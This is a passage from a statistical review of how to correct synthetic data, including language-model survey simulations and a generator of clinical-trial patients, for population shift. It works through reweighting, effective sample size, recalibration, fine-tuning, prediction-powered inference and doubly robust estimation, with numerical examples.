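| Median survival | 15.1 months | 14.5 (13.0–15.7) |
| Alive at 12 months | 66.0% | 60.1% (55.6–64.2) |
| Alive at 24 months | 29.0% | 22.4% (18.0–26.2) |
| Median time to progression or death | 7.1 months | 7.7 (7.3–8.2) |
| Alive without progression at 18 months | 19.1% | 8.5% (6.3–10.8) |

The forecast of median survival was good, but only three of the eleven published results fell inside the forecast intervals. Those intervals leave out some sources of error, including differences between trials that the generator's inputs don't capture. The trial's protocol had cited earlier studies of patients with the mutation, which found a median survival of about 12 months and about 7 months to progression or death. Compared with those figures, FRESH was much closer to the trial's result for survival but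 further from its result for progression.

The older trials provided no usable results for patients with the mutation, so the estimate of its effect came entirely from the generator. The generator's initial versions predicted that median survival with the mutation would be 88% of median survival without it, when the real figure was 45%. Choosing different versions and fine-tuning them on real patients lowered the prediction to 56–59% for patients eligible for the older trials.

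Treatment had also changed. Of the 139 control patients who received further drug treatment, 100 had a BRAF-targeting drug, which was not yet available during the older trials. This probably raised later survival, and matching patient characteristics could not correct for it.

### Density ratios and effective sample size

With individual target records, even without outcomes, an analyst can match combinations of characteristics as well as totals. The ideal weight for a synthetic record is the density ratio

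w(x) = p_T(x) / q(x)

where q(x) is how often the generator produces those characteristics. As in DISDE, the analyst estimates it with a classifier, here one trained to tell equal numbers of target and synthetic records apart. If the classifier gives a record a probability c of coming from the target, its weight is c/(1 − c). A record with c = 0.5 counts once, and one with c = 0.99 counts 99 times.

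The effective sample size measures how much precision these unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Suppose ten synthetic records describe eight young people and two old ones, and the target is 80% old. Each old person gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each young person 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 32.5, so the effective sample size is 100/32.5, or about 3. The two old people's records have 80% of the total weight, so any error in them will have a large effect on the result.

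The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the Korean cancer data. Weighting the 30,683 synthetic records to match the fourth hospital's share of perineural invasion would reduce the effective sample size to about 2,300, with 29% of the weight on 209 records. Generating more records would raise the effective sample size without adding any real patients. As Fuller and colleagues point out, the effective sample size of synthetic records measures computational efficiency, not how many patients' worth of information they contain.

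Tigre and Souto consider overlap adequate if the effective sample size is more than 10% of the actual one, and recommend abandoning the synthetic panel if it is below 1%. But the effective sample size can be high even when there is almost no overlap. It is high when the weights are similar, and if no synthetic record resembles the target, all of them may get similar tiny weights. Tigre and Souto therefore also check the classifier's AUROC, and abandon the panel if it exceeds 0.95.

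Reweighting doesn't correct for concept shift, even when overlap is good. When Tigre and Souto reweighted simulated respondents to represent older Republicans, the error in the respondents' average rating of their own party fell from 28.8 points to 14.5, and most of the remaining error came from unrealistic answers.

Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, trained a classifier to distinguish generated samples from real ones and used it to estimate density ratios, with which they weighted the generated samples. The weighting consistently improved standard quality scores. However, it moves the output towards the population the generator was trained on, so it corrects the generator's errors but not the difference between that population and the deployment population.

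*Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) targets a population that differs from the one the training data represent. Its method estimates the weights from a small reference dataset with the desired mix, and applies them to a larger, biased dataset while training the generator. The generator then produces a mix closer to the desired one, so users don't have to weight its output. The reference data need no labels for the characteristics that differ, but they have to represent the target population well.

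More recent methods start from a pretrained generator. Fuller and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Smith, Diamant and Trippe that finds the smallest change to the generator that would make its output match a set of required averages, then fine-tunes the generator to approximate that change. FRESH's adjusted patients could similarly serve as fine-tuning data, but Fuller and colleagues did not test this.

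### Recalibration and fine-tuning

Detecting concept shift requires real outcomes from the target population. With a modest number of them, a hospital can recalibrate a prediction model, which means adjusting its predicted risks to fit the observed outcomes. The simplest method multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor.

A model trained on the source would predict a 5% risk for young people and 20% for old people in the older, sicker target population, where the true risks are 5% and 30%. Multiplying all the odds by about 1.52 corrects the average, but it raises the predictions to 27.6% for old people and 7.4% for young people, which is almost 50% too high for the young.

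A separate factor for each age group would fix this, but small groups may have too few outcomes to estimate one reliably. Bi and colleagues describe a compromise called partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall estimate, more strongly when the group has little data.

Fine-tuning the generator on target data can correct many relationships at once but usually needs far more data. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on about 2.9 million survey responses, and that the models predicted new experiments with 30% and 26% less error than GPT-4o. It also reports that Distribution Shift Alignment, the fine-tuning method for simulated surveys, needed 53–69% less real data.

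Fine-tuning on the wrong population or task can make a model worse, which is known as negative transfer. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to estimate Americans' average daily calorie intake. When the models were given only demographic profiles, their estimates were off by 88% on average. After fine-tuning on answers to a large set of opinion questions, they were off by 181%. Fine-tuning on answers to the same diet question cut the error to 7.0%, slightly below the 7.6% error from reusing people's answers from the previous survey day.

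### Prediction-powered inference

Real answers can also correct an estimate without changing the model. Prediction-powered inference measures the model's average error on real cases and adds it to the synthetic estimate:

corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

One correction takes the average simulated answer across a large panel and adds the average difference between real and simulated answers in a smaller group for which both are available. If 50% of the simulated panel supports a policy, and the smaller group's support is 44% in reality and 51% in simulation, the corrected estimate is 50 + (44 − 51) = 43%.

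The method works even if the simulated answers are badly biased, as long as the people who gave real answers are a random sample of the target population. Krsteski and colleagues tested it on the diet question and two opinion questions, using 100 real answers each time. The table gives the average percentage error across the three questions.

| How the model simulated answers | Before correction | After correction |
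|---|---|---|
| From demographic profiles | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| From personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |
| After fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| After fine-tuning on other opinion questions | 86.2% | 3.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the real answers. The corrected estimates were about 1–7% more precise on average than estimates from the 100 real answers alone. To get this gain, Krsteski and colleagues had to multiply the simulated answers by a factor λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ fixed at 1, as in the formula above, the corrected estimates were 32–43% less precise than those from the real answers alone.

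The formula adds the noise in the simulated answers to the noise in the real ones. Suppose real and simulated answers have equal variance and a correlation of ρ across people, and the simulated panel is very large. With λ = 1, the variance of the corrected estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance from the real answers alone, so the correction improves precision only if ρ is above 0.5. Setting λ = ρ minimizes the variance, multiplying it by 1 − ρ².

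In the stricter test of digital twins, the correlation was about 0.20. With the best λ, the correction then makes 100 real answers as informative as 104 uncorrected answers, but with λ = 1 it makes them only as informative as 63. If the correlation were 0.8, the best λ would make them as informative as 278. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves a lot of data collection only when the model predicts individuals well.

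How researchers divide their real answers between fine-tuning and correction also matters. They can't reliably measure a fine-tuned model's error with the same answers they used to fine-tune it. Krsteski and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of real answers, using most of them for the correction gave better estimates than using them all for fine-tuning.

Correcting the overall estimate can make the estimates for some subgroups worse. Tigre and Souto report that in Krsteski and colleagues' study, this correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% and reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%. This can happen because the same correction is applied to everyone. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women, and simulated support is 10 points too low among men and correct among women. The overall correction adds 5 points to both groups, which makes the estimate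 for women 5 points too high. A reliable estimate for women needs a correction based on data from women.

In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) developed a more flexible form of prediction-powered inference that learns how real answers depend on both the simulated answer and people's characteristics. They prove that, in large samples, the method is never less precise than using the real answers alone, even if it learns this relationship badly. Like other forms, it assumes that people with and without real answers come from the same population.

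### Doubly robust estimation

People who answer a survey often differ from those who don't, so prediction-powered inference may measure the model's error on unrepresentative people. Doubly robust estimation can correct for this if the analyst has records of everyone the survey invited, including their characteristics and whether they replied. It uses a response model to estimate the probability π̂(x) that someone with characteristics x replies, and an outcome model to predict their answer, μ̂(x). Both models can include a language model's simulated answer as an input.

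The estimate is the average, over everyone invited, of

μ̂(x) + [R/π̂(x)] × [y − μ̂(x)]

where R is 1 for people who replied and 0 for the rest. People who did not reply contribute only their predicted answer. For people who did, the formula also adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar people who did not reply. If everyone has the same known chance of replying, this is essentially prediction-powered inference, as Ji and colleagues explain.

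The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. For people with characteristics x, the expected error is

(1 − π/π̂) × (μ̂ − μ)

where π and μ are the true reply probability and average answer. If either model is right, one factor is zero and so is the error.

Suppose a survey invites 500 young and 500 old people. Support for a new tax is 60% among the young and 30% among the old, so overall support is 45%. But 20% of the young people and 60% of the old people reply, so support among the 400 who reply is 37.5%. A wrong response model might assume that everyone has a 40% chance of replying, and a wrong outcome model might predict support of 70% among the young and 20% among the old.

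| Doubly robust estimate | Response model right | Response model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model right | 45% | 45% |
| Outcome model wrong | 45% | 50% |

With both models wrong, the estimate is 5 points too high.

Tigre and Souto tested the method in simulations where they knew the true value. Coverage in the table is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained that value, so it should be about 95%.

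| | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | Below 0.001 | 95–96% |
| Only the response model right | 0.003–0.030 | 99–100% |
| Only the outcome model right | Below 0.001 | 88–94% |
| Both models wrong | 0.06–0.27 | 0–81% |
| Replying depends on the unseen answer | About 0.233 | 0–0.2% |

Bias stayed below 0.03 whenever at least one model was right, except in the last row. Even when bias was this low, the confidence intervals could be too narrow.

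The last row covers surveys in which, for example, people who dislike a product are less likely to reply than others with the same recorded characteristics. Bias was about 0.233 whichever models were right, and almost none of the intervals contained the true value.

Tigre and Souto found the same pattern in real survey data by hiding some of the respondents' answers in the American National Election Studies. The bias was at most 0.03 points on a 100-point scale when the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded characteristics, but 5.3 to 5.7 points when that chance depended on the answer itself.

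In an earlier version of Tigre and Souto's correction, the term meant to correct the language model's errors cancelled out of the formula, so it had no effect. The results often looked good anyway, because the average of the real answers supplied most of the estimate. Comparing a corrected estimate with one from the real answers alone would help expose such a mistake.

### When only new data will help

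Some population differences can't be corrected with the available data. Reweighting can't represent kinds of people who are missing from the source data. If outcomes differ between similar people in the two populations and the analyst has no outcome data from the target population, the analyst can't know the size or even the direction of the error.

Missing answers are just as limiting when whether people reply depends on what their answer would be. In the tax example, 1,000 people were invited and 400 replied, of whom 150 support the tax. The other 600 could all oppose it or all support it, so overall support among those invited could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. No model can narrow that range without an assumption about the people who did not reply.

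The records needed for a correction may also be missing. Tigre and Souto give the example of a company that buys answers from a ready-made panel of 200 people and gets no information about who declined to take part. The company can compare these answers with simulated ones, but it can't use this doubly robust correction because it can't estimate anyone's probability of replying. It can still use the panel's average if the panel was a representative sample.

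In these cases, the analyst needs outcomes from a random sample of the target population that includes the missing groups. If many people don't reply, the analyst can follow up intensively with a random selection of them to learn how their answers differ from those of people who did. If the analyst only wants to estimate one prevalence, that sample may make the synthetic data unnecessary.
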